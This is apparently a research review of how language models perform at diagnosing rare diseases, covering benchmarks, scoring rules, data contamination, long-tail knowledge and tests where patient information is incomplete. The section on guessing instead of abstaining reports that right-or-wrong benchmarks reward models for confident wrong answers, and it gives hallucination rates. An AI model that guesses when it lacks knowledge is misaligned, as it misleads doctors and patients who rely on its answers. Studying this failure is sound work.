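Unaided models have also outperformed Exomiser on phenotype terms. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports the DeepRare developers' own tests, in which a reasoning model without tools reached a top-1 accuracy of about 33%, second only to DeepRare and ahead of the traditional programs.

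### Why the scores differ so much

Some of the high scores come from easy cases. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier study of 63 genetic conditions in which the researchers wrote each case description themselves from two to five characteristic findings. Models listed the right disease among their top ten diagnoses for 81% to 89% of these textbook-like cases. Real patients have unrelated findings and lack some of the characteristic ones.

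The same program can score very differently on cases from different sources. Jiang and colleagues ran their matching program on three of the patient collections in RareBench, keeping only the ultra-rare diseases. Its top-1 accuracy was 53.8% on 39 Canadian cases, 19.8% on 177 cases from one German collection and zero on 27 cases from another. The groups are small, but a difference this large between two studies doesn't necessarily mean that one used a better model.

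Marking is the second large source of disagreement. Reese and colleagues found 36 earlier publications that tested language models on differential diagnosis, and people marked the answers by hand in 34 of them. Half of the studies had 78 cases or fewer. Scores varied widely even between teams that used the same teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

In one case, a pregnant woman had a heart attack, probably caused by a tear in a coronary artery, and GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around the time of birth. A generous marker might give some credit because both are heart problems associated with pregnancy, although the treatments differ. In another case, the patient had a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of an artificial blood vessel, and GPT-4 suggested an infected heart valve. Both answers are wrong under strict marking.

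Asking for a gene instead of a disease avoids such judgments but makes the task harder, because one gene can cause many diseases and many genes can cause the same disease. In a study that asked for the gene in 276 published cases, GPT-4 included the right one in its top ten for only about one case in eight.

RareArena used GPT-4o to grade the models' answers and measured its agreement with two clinicians using kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For first answers, kappa was 0.95 with one clinician and 0.97 with the other. For lists of five, it was 0.83 and 0.87. Kappa between the two clinicians was 0.89. Automatic grading therefore looks about as reliable as a second doctor, though GPT-4o was also one of the models under test.

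The scoring rule can also change the result. The original RareArena rule counted a broad parent category as a partial match. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, who include some of the RareArena team, counted a parent category only if it contained fewer than ten disorders. They also limited their test set to three cases per disease so that frequently reported diseases would not dominate. Under these conditions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 38.4% top-5 accuracy on the screening task and DeepSeek-R1 reached 35.5%, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o under the old conditions. Both newer models are strong reasoners, so the change of test probably explains much of the difference.

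### Whether the models had read the cases

Contamination is the hardest of these problems to measure, because most test cases are published reports. OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so the data could include any report published before then.

A model should learn about diseases by reading, but it shouldn't already have read about the patient it is asked to diagnose. If a report describes a child with an unusual combination of findings and names the diagnosis, a model that remembers the report can give the right answer without being able to diagnose another child.

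Reese and colleagues discuss a study in which a system built around GPT-3.5 listed the right disease in its top ten for 165 of 238 cases (69.3%). Its developers had trained it on the same 238 cases, so its accuracy on new patients is unknown.

Ao and colleagues took their cases from a published repository and did not test for contamination. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tried to limit it by using reworded case reports, but accept that they could not rule it out. They also tested models on unpublished records from four hospitals. Given full notes from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 still had the right disease in their top five in about 62% of cases, so memorised reports cannot explain all of the models' success.

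A cleaner test would use only cases published after a model's training data ends. Researchers would have to repeat it for each new model, and there might be no new cases of the rarest diseases.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer general models do better than older ones, but the size of the improvement is hard to determine. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single diagnosis in each of 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Gemini 2.5 Pro got 38.6% right and GPT-5 mini 36.9%, while the older GPT-4o mini got 16.5%.

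These scores are weak evidence about real patients. The plots are fictional and have detailed summaries online. Each model also wrote its own version of every case from a fan site before diagnosing it, so the models did not all answer the same questions. Answers were marked by how similar their spelling was to the correct diagnosis. The gain between model generations is more believable than the scores.

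In June 2026, Chen, Zhou and colleagues reused the Reese cases to test gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1, Exomiser and LIRICAL. A model they had fine-tuned for rare diseases had the highest top-5 accuracy, 48.2%, so every unaided model scored lower. In the original benchmark, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy must have been between its top-3 score of 46.3% and its top-10 score of 58.5%. The fine-tuned model's lead over Exomiser therefore depends on the rerun, which used different marking.

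On 1,196 of the RareBench cases, unaided gpt-oss-120b had the highest top-5 accuracy, at 55.0%, but LIRICAL ranked the right disease first more often than any language model did.

The most recent large test is by Jiang and colleagues, from August 2026. They drew 2,000 cases at random from the 10,374 and gave each system the patient's phenotype terms. The strongest language model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released model with 1.6 trillion weights. They ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning.

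| System | Less rare diseases, top-1 | Less rare diseases, top-5 | Ultra-rare diseases, top-1 | Ultra-rare diseases, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 53.7% | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 50.9% | 18.6% | 22.9% |
| Exomiser, phenotype terms only | 21.2% | 42% | 13.3% | 28% |

The model scored higher than Exomiser on the first answer, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues scored the models on whether they named the right disease, and Exomiser on whether it named the right gene out of about 20,000. Despite the harder task, Exomiser matched the model on ultra-rare diseases when the first five answers were counted.

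The study's own matching program is a fairer comparison, because it also ranks diseases. After the milder correction for overlapping sources, it scored 25.6% on ultra-rare diseases, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Among ultra-rare patients for whom none of the matching terms in the profile came from the patient's own publication, the program scored 9.7% and the model 19.3%. These diseases also have shorter profiles, averaging about 40 terms instead of 84, which puts a matching program at a disadvantage. Whether the program or the model is ahead therefore depends on the correction for overlap, and neither correction accounts for the model's own exposure to the reports.

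The scores on less rare diseases also need some caution. In the full collection, that group has 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the cases. A model that recognises this well-known condition therefore gets a large share of the cases right.

The gain from reasoning is also smaller than it looks. With reasoning on, the model answered only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those it left unanswered were harder than average. On the cases it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

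Jiang and colleagues did not test any proprietary model, so their results may understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do. They tested eight small open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and none ranked the right ultra-rare disease first more than 4.6% of the time. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning, ranked the wrong disease first for nearly four in five of the patients with ultra-rare diseases it assessed. Its top five answers included the right disease for only about 4 more patients in 100 than its first answer alone.

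## Why models learn rare diseases poorly

A language model recalls a fact more reliably the more often the fact appears in its training text, and the published text on many rare diseases consists of a handful of reports. Larger models have narrowed the gap in recall between common and rare diseases. However, models can often describe a rare disease fairly well when given its name and then fail to identify it from a patient's findings. Many also guess when they lack the relevant information.

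### How often the training text states a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a set of ordinary factual questions. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

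The team checked whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest training documents. The team also retrained a smaller model after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions did badly on questions that had few. The document counts were rough, since only a third of the counted documents in a manual check contained enough to answer the question.

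The numbers for rare diseases are near the bottom of that range. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a rare disease model whose developers searched textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedias in several languages and gathered 35,722 entries on 6,820 rare diseases, or about five each. Case reports are just as scarce and much more unevenly spread across diseases. In one version of the patient collection that Reese and colleagues used, half of the diseases had five patients or fewer, while one had 462.

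*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested whether models could expand the abbreviations doctors use in notes. The more often an abbreviation and its meaning appeared together in the training text, the more often models expanded it correctly, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. But an abbreviation's frequency in the training text barely correlated with its frequency in hospital discharge notes (0.15).

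### What larger models have changed

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. They extended the trend for BLOOM in a straight line and arrived at more than 10^18 weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, about 600,000 times fewer.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot produce when asked. To test storage, they had the model continue the original passage from just before the answer. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction. For example, to test whether a model can recall that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, they might ask where Oasis first played,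 or which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The tests covered 2,150 facts and 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for obscure and popular facts differed by only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

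Models found questions that reversed the order of the original text especially hard. They could often pick the right answer from a list but could not produce it on their own. This matters for diagnosis because a case report or textbook usually names the disease and then lists the findings, while a doctor starts with the findings and has to identify the disease.

Wikipedia is an easy test, though, because developers are likely to include it in their training data and may give it priority. A model may never have stored a finding that appears in a single case report. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning helped only slightly on ultra-rare diseases, which suggests that this happens. Reasoning should have helped more if DeepSeek-V4-Pro had learned the findings but failed to retrieve them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field,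 similarly concludes that larger models do better on average but still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge.

### Facts that appear only once

Models make some errors because of how they are trained, even if the training text contains no mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the error rate of a base model, which has only been through pre-training. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that cannot be worked out from other information. If the base model always answers, its error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training text.

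As an example with invented numbers, suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements that name the gene behind a disease and, for now, that nobody could guess the gene from the disease.

| Diseases | Times the text names the gene of each | Statements in total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 well-known diseases | 40 on average | 8,000 |
| 500 diseases | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 diseases | 1 | 1,000 |

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of statements. Here it is 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10%.

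The model may remember all 1,000 of those facts perfectly. They matter because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of things seen only once estimates the chance that the next thing will be new. If someone kept collecting statements from the same source, about 10% of the new ones would concern diseases that the training text never mentioned. A model asked about those diseases could only pick a gene at random, and it would nearly always be wrong.

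The 10% figure also holds only if people ask about each disease as often as the text mentions it, which isn't the case in a genetics clinic. If the catalogue in this example held 3,000 diseases and the clinic asked about each one equally often, 43% of its questions would be about the 1,300 diseases the model had never read about.

The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

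W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. Pre-training tends to make δ small. For birthdays, W is 364. With 100 million training statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, less δ.

With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing for the gene example. Turing's estimate is still good at that size, but the proof needs far more text than exists on most medical subjects. Simulations by Miao and Kearns in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) still support the general idea, with the rate of false statements rising roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once.

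The limit applies only partly to rare diseases, mainly because their features follow patterns. A model that has read about thirty inherited muscle diseases can reasonably infer that a new one causes weakness, poor feeding and late walking. Because it may be right about diseases it has barely read about, its error rate can fall below the singleton rate. Which gene causes a disease is closer to an arbitrary fact, although for a muscle disease, a gene active in muscle is still a better guess than one active only in the eye.

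The formula also works only when a question has many possible wrong answers. "Which gene?" has about 20,000, but "does this disease cause seizures?" has only one, so the second term equals 2 and the formula no longer sets a limit. It also applies to base models, while the chat models that doctors use have had further training, which can teach them to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and declined all others.

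### What six models could write about 10,892 diseases

Most studies test models on patients, whose cases together cover only a few hundred diseases. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) instead tested six models on all 10,892 conditions in Orphanet, giving them the name of each condition and asking for its main features and the genes that cause it. The list is longer than Orphanet's official total, presumably because it includes subtypes and groups. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four open models with between 3 billion and 70 billion weights.

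Software turned the models' free text into phenotype terms, and three of the small models voted on whether each match was correct. People checked the matches for 500 diseases and found that 2.5% were wrong. The team then compared the models' lists with those compiled by curators.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of terms on both lists by the number of distinct terms across both lists. Suppose the curated list for a disease contains "absence seizure" and "low muscle tone", and a model writes "seizure" and "low muscle tone". One of the three distinct terms is on both lists, so the index is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33.

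That is harsh, because "seizure" is nearly right. The other measure, semantic similarity, gives credit for close terms. It pairs each term with the closest term on the other list and scores the pair by the information content of the most specific category that covers both. Suppose "seizure" has an information content of 2.30, "absence seizure" 4.61 and "low muscle tone" 0.69.

| Comparison | Seizure term | Low muscle tone | Average |
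|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list against curated list | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Curated list against itself | 4.61 | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| Model's list against itself | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

Dividing 1.50 by the average of the two self-comparisons, 2.07, gives a similarity of 0.72. Identical lists would score 1.

On the real lists, the median overlap was below 0.10 for all six models, and below 0.05 for three of the smaller ones. Counting only the features frequent in each disease barely raised the median, to 0.11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4o. Similarity was higher, at about 0.55 for these two models and 0.40 for the open ones. Smaller models tended to write short lists of very general terms, such as "intellectual disability".

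The overlap figures make the models look worse than they are. The models were asked to name the main features, while the curated lists average 18 to 20 terms and one has 211. A model that listed ten correct terms for a disease with twenty would score only 0.5. Curated lists are also incomplete. Groza and colleagues checked 130 features that the two commercial models had proposed for genetic diseases in parts of the body that Orphanet's lists didn't cover. Published case reports supported 42% of them, another 27% were already in the OMIM catalogue, and 31% were wrong.

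The models did better on genes than on symptoms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64% of the known causal genes for a typical disease and GPT-4o named 61%, while the open models named 35% to 50%. Every model also named genes that the catalogues did not list, and its precision was lower than its recall. The better results for genes might be unexpected if a gene is closer to an arbitrary fact than a symptom is. Groza and colleagues attribute them to wording, because authors always refer to a gene by one standard symbol, whereas doctors can describe weak muscles in dozens of ways.

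The study also found no meaningful relationship between how common a disease is and how well the models described it. The models' lists for pseudopseudohypoparathyroidism, an ultra-rare hormone disorder, were about as accurate as those for tuberous sclerosis, which is far more common. Groza and colleagues conclude that the models' output reflects more than how often a disease appears on the web.

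That conclusion goes a little too far, because the number of patients is a poor measure of how much has been written about a disease. Researchers may write a great deal about a disease with ten known patients if it reveals how a hormone works. Still, text frequency doesn't seem to be the only factor. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases mentioned about equally often in the training text, ultra-rare diseases were still harder to diagnose than less rare ones, though they had too few matched pairs to rule out text frequency as the main cause.

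### Good descriptions but weak rankings

Groza and colleagues then tested whether the models' descriptions were good enough to use. They replaced the curated disease profiles in LIRICAL, the program that multiplies likelihood ratios, with each model's profiles in turn, and ran it on 8,174 published cases of 516 diseases.

Every set of model-written profiles did worse than the standard curated set, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did as well as curated profiles from Orphanet, and GPT-4o's came close. The standard set may have benefited from the overlap between profiles and test cases that Jiang and colleagues measured.

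When given the same patients directly and asked for a ranked list of diseases, the models rarely put the right disease in the top ten more than 10% of the time. So they could write a usable description of a disease but usually could not identify the disease from its description.

LIRICAL compares the patient with every disease in its catalogue, whereas a language model names a few diseases in sequence and never compares the patient with the rest. LIRICAL's disease profiles also don't need to be accurate. If the true disease matches the patient somewhat better than the others do, it will rank first, even if its profile lacks half of its features. Calderon and colleagues' results on reversed questions are consistent with this difference, although they did not test diseases.

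The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In Chimirri and colleagues' test, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in about 20% of cases from the same collection, which is hard to reconcile with a top-ten score of about 10%. Groza and colleagues used a different prompt and required an exact disease name in their main comparison. Accepting a broader disease category raised the scores, and LIRICAL cannot lose points for imprecise names because it returns catalogue codes. But naming cannot fully explain the models' weakness in ranking, because Exomiser also outperformed GPT-4o in the Reese benchmark, where the scoring was more lenient.

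This suggests that knowing more facts would not necessarily make a model better at diagnosis. The model may use its knowledge better when it writes profiles for a ranking program, or reasons over candidates supplied by another program, than when it is asked for a diagnosis directly.

### Diseases newer than the training data

A model learns nothing after its training cut-off, the date when its developers stop adding text. Researchers describe an estimated 250 to 280 new rare diseases each year, according to Angelman Syndrome News' *List of Rare Diseases Tops 10,000*. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so at that rate it would lack roughly 800 to 900 diseases described by December 2026.

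Some of these will be newly identified genetic subtypes of a known disease, and an older model might still name the broader disease. It cannot name an entirely new disease, and the older diseases it lists instead would not show that the correct diagnosis is missing.

A model also knows less about recent diseases than its cut-off date suggests. A disease first described a month before the cut-off may appear in only one paper, with no reviews, catalogue entries or further cases to repeat its features. Groza and colleagues expect models to do worse on newly defined diseases for this reason, but they did not measure the effect. Developers can fix this by retraining the model or by letting it look up new findings when it answers a question.

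### Guessing instead of abstaining

Common benchmarks reward a model for guessing when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 20% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so training for high scores will produce a model that guesses. If 9 points were deducted for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 7 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence.

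Rare disease benchmarks have the same flaw. Under top-k accuracy, an empty list and a list of ten wrong diseases both score zero.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises guessing. It has 6,000 difficult questions from six fields, including health. Models have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, so it measures how often the model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In late 2025, GPT-5 had the joint highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions.

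The models of late 2026 have learned far more. Artificial Analysis made the current version of its test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, yet Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table combines figures from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and some of the counts are calculated from the published scores.

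| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy but has a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.2, but it gets 21 fewer questions right. Fable's extra knowledge may be more useful to a doctor who can check answers quickly, while a doctor who can't may be better served by Carbon's caution.

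These questions have short, exact answers, unlike a diagnosis. A doctor who asks for ten possible diseases also gives the model no way to abstain. The test provides little evidence about new diseases either, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on facts first published in 2025.

On actual rare disease cases, models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Jiang and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each disease, and the small open models were badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases. Depending on the model, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones anywhere from barely better than chance to quite well. Even the best model, which usually gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, gave percentages that were far too high.

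Better confidence scores would not make a weak model reliable. If a model is right in a share p of all cases but answers only a share c of them, its accuracy on the cases it answers can't exceed p ÷ c. The best of the small open models is right in 4.6% of ultra-rare disease cases. Even if its confidence scores ranked its answers perfectly and it answered only for the 10% of patients with the highest scores, it would be right at most 46% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning is right in 22.4% of cases, enough to fill that 10% with correct answers, so the obstacle for stronger models is identifying which answers are correct.

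## Incomplete and cluttered patient information

The published cases behind most of these scores are tidier than real patients' records. The cases that Reese and colleagues assembled had about 16 phenotype terms per patient, while a doctor at a first appointment may have only two or three findings. A hospital record contains too many. When researchers extracted phenotype terms from the discharge notes of 145 patients, they got about 128 for each, with nothing to mark the few that pointed to a rare disease.

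Models do worse when patient information is incomplete or cluttered than when it is complete and tidy. But doctors also do worse with little information, and in a test on emergency patients, one model lost less accuracy than two experienced physicians did.

### One patient at two stages

A hypothetical 19-year-old student sees a doctor about a new tremor and low mood. At this first visit, the doctor has only a history and an examination. A model might suggest anxiety, an overactive thyroid, a medication side effect and essential tremor, a common and usually mild condition. All four are reasonable, and all are far more common than the student's actual illness, Wilson disease. This inherited disorder affects roughly 1 person in 30,000 and causes copper to build up in the liver and brain. Drugs that remove copper work well, but damage from before treatment can be permanent.

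The doctor tests for what is on the list of possible diagnoses. The thyroid result is normal, and a routine blood panel shows slightly raised liver enzymes. The patient is a student, so the doctor can easily attribute the enzymes to alcohol, and anxiety still fits the other symptoms. Nobody measures the copper-carrying protein in the blood or looks for the brown rings that copper leaves around the cornea, because only a suspicion of Wilson disease would prompt those tests. If the first list had included Wilson disease, even in eighth place, the doctor could have ordered a cheap blood test.

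A case report on the same student would mention the rings and the low protein, and almost any model could then name the disease. A high score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence that a model would have led the doctor to the right test. Longer lists of possible diagnoses also have a drawback, since almost no one with a tremor has Wilson disease.

### Rare diseases before the test results

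In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest staged test on rare diseases, with 8,567 cases. The models received the patient's age, sex, history and examination findings at the first visit, and also laboratory and imaging results at the follow-up. Unaided GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases at the first visit and 81.0% at the follow-up. Its top-5 accuracy rose from 72.3% to 91.9%, so its first five suggestions missed the right disease in more than a quarter of cases at the first visit.

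Even the first-visit score is probably too high. The rare cases come largely from published reports, which may have been in GPT-5's training data. An automated process also extracted the first-visit text from a finished report, so it contains the details the author thought worth mentioning. For the student with the tremor, those might include a cousin who died young of liver disease.

In *HPOQuest*, Zaripova, Navab and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing the same patients with less information. They ran the agent system DeepRare on four RareBench collections, first with every recorded phenotype term and then with only three. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points in each collection, for example from 45.0% to 33.2% in the largest. Two of the three terms were the patient's most unusual ones, and a real first visit may not reveal anything so distinctive.

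The RareLens team also tested whether models can recognize from first-visit information that a patient might have a rare disease. On a mix of rare and ordinary cases, GPT-5 gave a rare case a higher risk score than an ordinary one about 90% of the time. In a separate set of 1,287 cases, 23 unaided physicians flagged 36.9% of the rare ones, while the team's own screening model flagged 78.4%.

In the main screening test, about 27% of the cases were rare, and 82% of the model's alarms were right. If 5% of patients had a rare disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only about 39% of the alarms right. The researchers also found their case reports by searching for rare diseases, while many of the ordinary cases came from hospital records, so the model could partly have been telling case reports from hospital records.

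### Choosing the first specialist

*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether 14 models could choose a suitable specialty for patients who had not yet been diagnosed. The study used 629 rare disease cases, reduced to what a first visit would reveal. Each model answered every case five times, choosing from a list of 30 specialties. Two clinicians had agreed on the acceptable answers, often more than one per case.

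Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 71.4%, and GPT-5.1 scored 69.5%. Claude answered each case five times, and on average 96.5% of its answers matched its most frequent answer to that case. It was wrong 28.6% of the time, so it must have made most of its errors on every run.

On a subset of 78 published cases, the models averaged 59.8%, three nurses averaged 49.1%, and three computer science graduates with no medical training averaged 45.7%. The nurses had no special training in rare diseases, and their lead over the graduates was small enough to be due to chance. Song and colleagues did not test family doctors, who make this decision in many countries.

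Having few findings did not lower accuracy much here. It was 71.8% for patients with one or two phenotype terms, 74.1% for those with 14 or more, and lower in between. A single striking finding may be enough to choose a department, even when it fits dozens of diseases.

### Scores at each stage of a case

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, from GPT-4o to Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages. At each stage, the model had to select all the correct answers from a list, first for the differential diagnosis, then for tests, the final diagnosis and management. The researchers ran every case three times, turned off web search and did not enable optional reasoning settings.

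The failure rate, the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly, was highest for the differential diagnosis, "often exceeding 0.80", and lowest for the final diagnosis, with testing and management in between. Press accounts are less careful. HealthDay (2026) reported failure rates above 80% in every model for the differential and below 40% for the final diagnosis, while *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reported that more than 90% of final diagnoses were correct. The two figures for the final diagnosis are hard to reconcile unless they were scored differently.

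An 80% failure rate overstates how often a model misjudges individual options, because a model failed a question if it missed one right option or selected one wrong one. If a question lists ten diseases and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10). A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so part of the difference in failure rates between the stages comes from the format of the questions.

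*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 cases from the same manual. It gave partial credit, based on the share of the correct options that each model selected.

| Stage | Rao and colleagues: accuracy relative to choosing tests | Chai and Zomorrodi: correct options selected |
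|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 points lower | 62% to 72% |
| Choosing tests | (baseline) | 39% to 51% |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher | 97% to 98% |
| Management or treatment | 5 points higher | 74% to 82% |

Both teams found final diagnosis the easiest stage but disagreed about the hardest. Chai and Zomorrodi did not penalise wrong selections, which favours a model that selects too many diseases. They also tried adding worked examples and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. The best version raised Gemini's score for choosing tests from 46.5% to 71.5%, but both versions lowered GPT-4o's score on the differential diagnosis from 68.6% to below 60%.

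Rao and colleagues also combined the five types of question (the fifth covered miscellaneous reasoning) into a single score called PrIME-LLM. They plotted a model's accuracy on five axes spaced evenly around a circle, joined the points, and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies around the circle are a, b, c, d and e, that works out as:

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

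The scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The measure is meant to reward balance, but it barely does. A model with 85% on every axis scores 0.72, and so does a model with the same average but 60% on the differential and just over 91% on the rest. The measure mostly squares the average accuracy, which spreads the models out without changing their order much.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer. They may be right, but the failure rate doesn't establish this, because a model also fails if it keeps a disease it should have ruled out. The test was also easier than clinical practice, because the researchers supplied the next set of findings whatever the model had answered. In the student's case, that would mean providing the copper result even if nobody had asked for it. The researchers also did not test doctors on the same questions,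 and doctors might fail many of them under the same rule.

### Emergency patients at three stages

The strongest evidence that models can cope with little information comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). For 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital, OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians read the text of the health record as it stood at three moments and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether o1 or a physician had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

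| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 scored 14.5 points lower at arrival than at admission, while the two physicians scored 23.6 and 19.7 points lower. The records were also unedited. So the poor differentials in the MSD Manual cases do not mean that models are worse than doctors when information is limited. The two studies also measured different things. Brodeur and colleagues required a list to contain the right disease, but such a list can still miss several others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

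The patients came from an emergency department, where people seldom have a rare disease. The physicians, like the model, worked from text alone and could not see or question the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noted that the task was a blinded second opinion and did not involve real-time decisions or managing patients. On a separate set of training cases, an earlier version of o1 was no better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

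Results on newer models are mixed. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested models on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

### Rare diseases in discharge notes

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on cluttered hospital patient records from MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of anonymised records from one hospital. Earlier work had identified rare diseases in such records from billing codes, but more than half of Orphanet's entries have no directly matching code, so the team searched the notes instead.

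The team sampled 1,000 patients. A program built on language models searched their notes for rare diseases, checked each candidate and matched it to an Orphanet entry. It found mentions in 223 patients. Four medical students then read each mention in context and decided whether the patient had the disease. The team kept the mentions on which at least three students agreed, which left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses covering 120 different rare diseases.

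The same program extracted phenotype terms from the discharge summaries, an average of 127.9 per patient. The researchers gave each model a patient's terms and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 35.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 30.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
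| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 22.6% |

Llama did best, ahead of OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training. But Llama still missed about 60% of the diseases, even though the findings came from a note that named the disease.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues found that patients usually had at least one phenotype term that also appears in Orphanet's profile of their disease, whether or not a model identified the disease. They argue that the relevant information was therefore present and that the models failed to rank the correct disease above the others.

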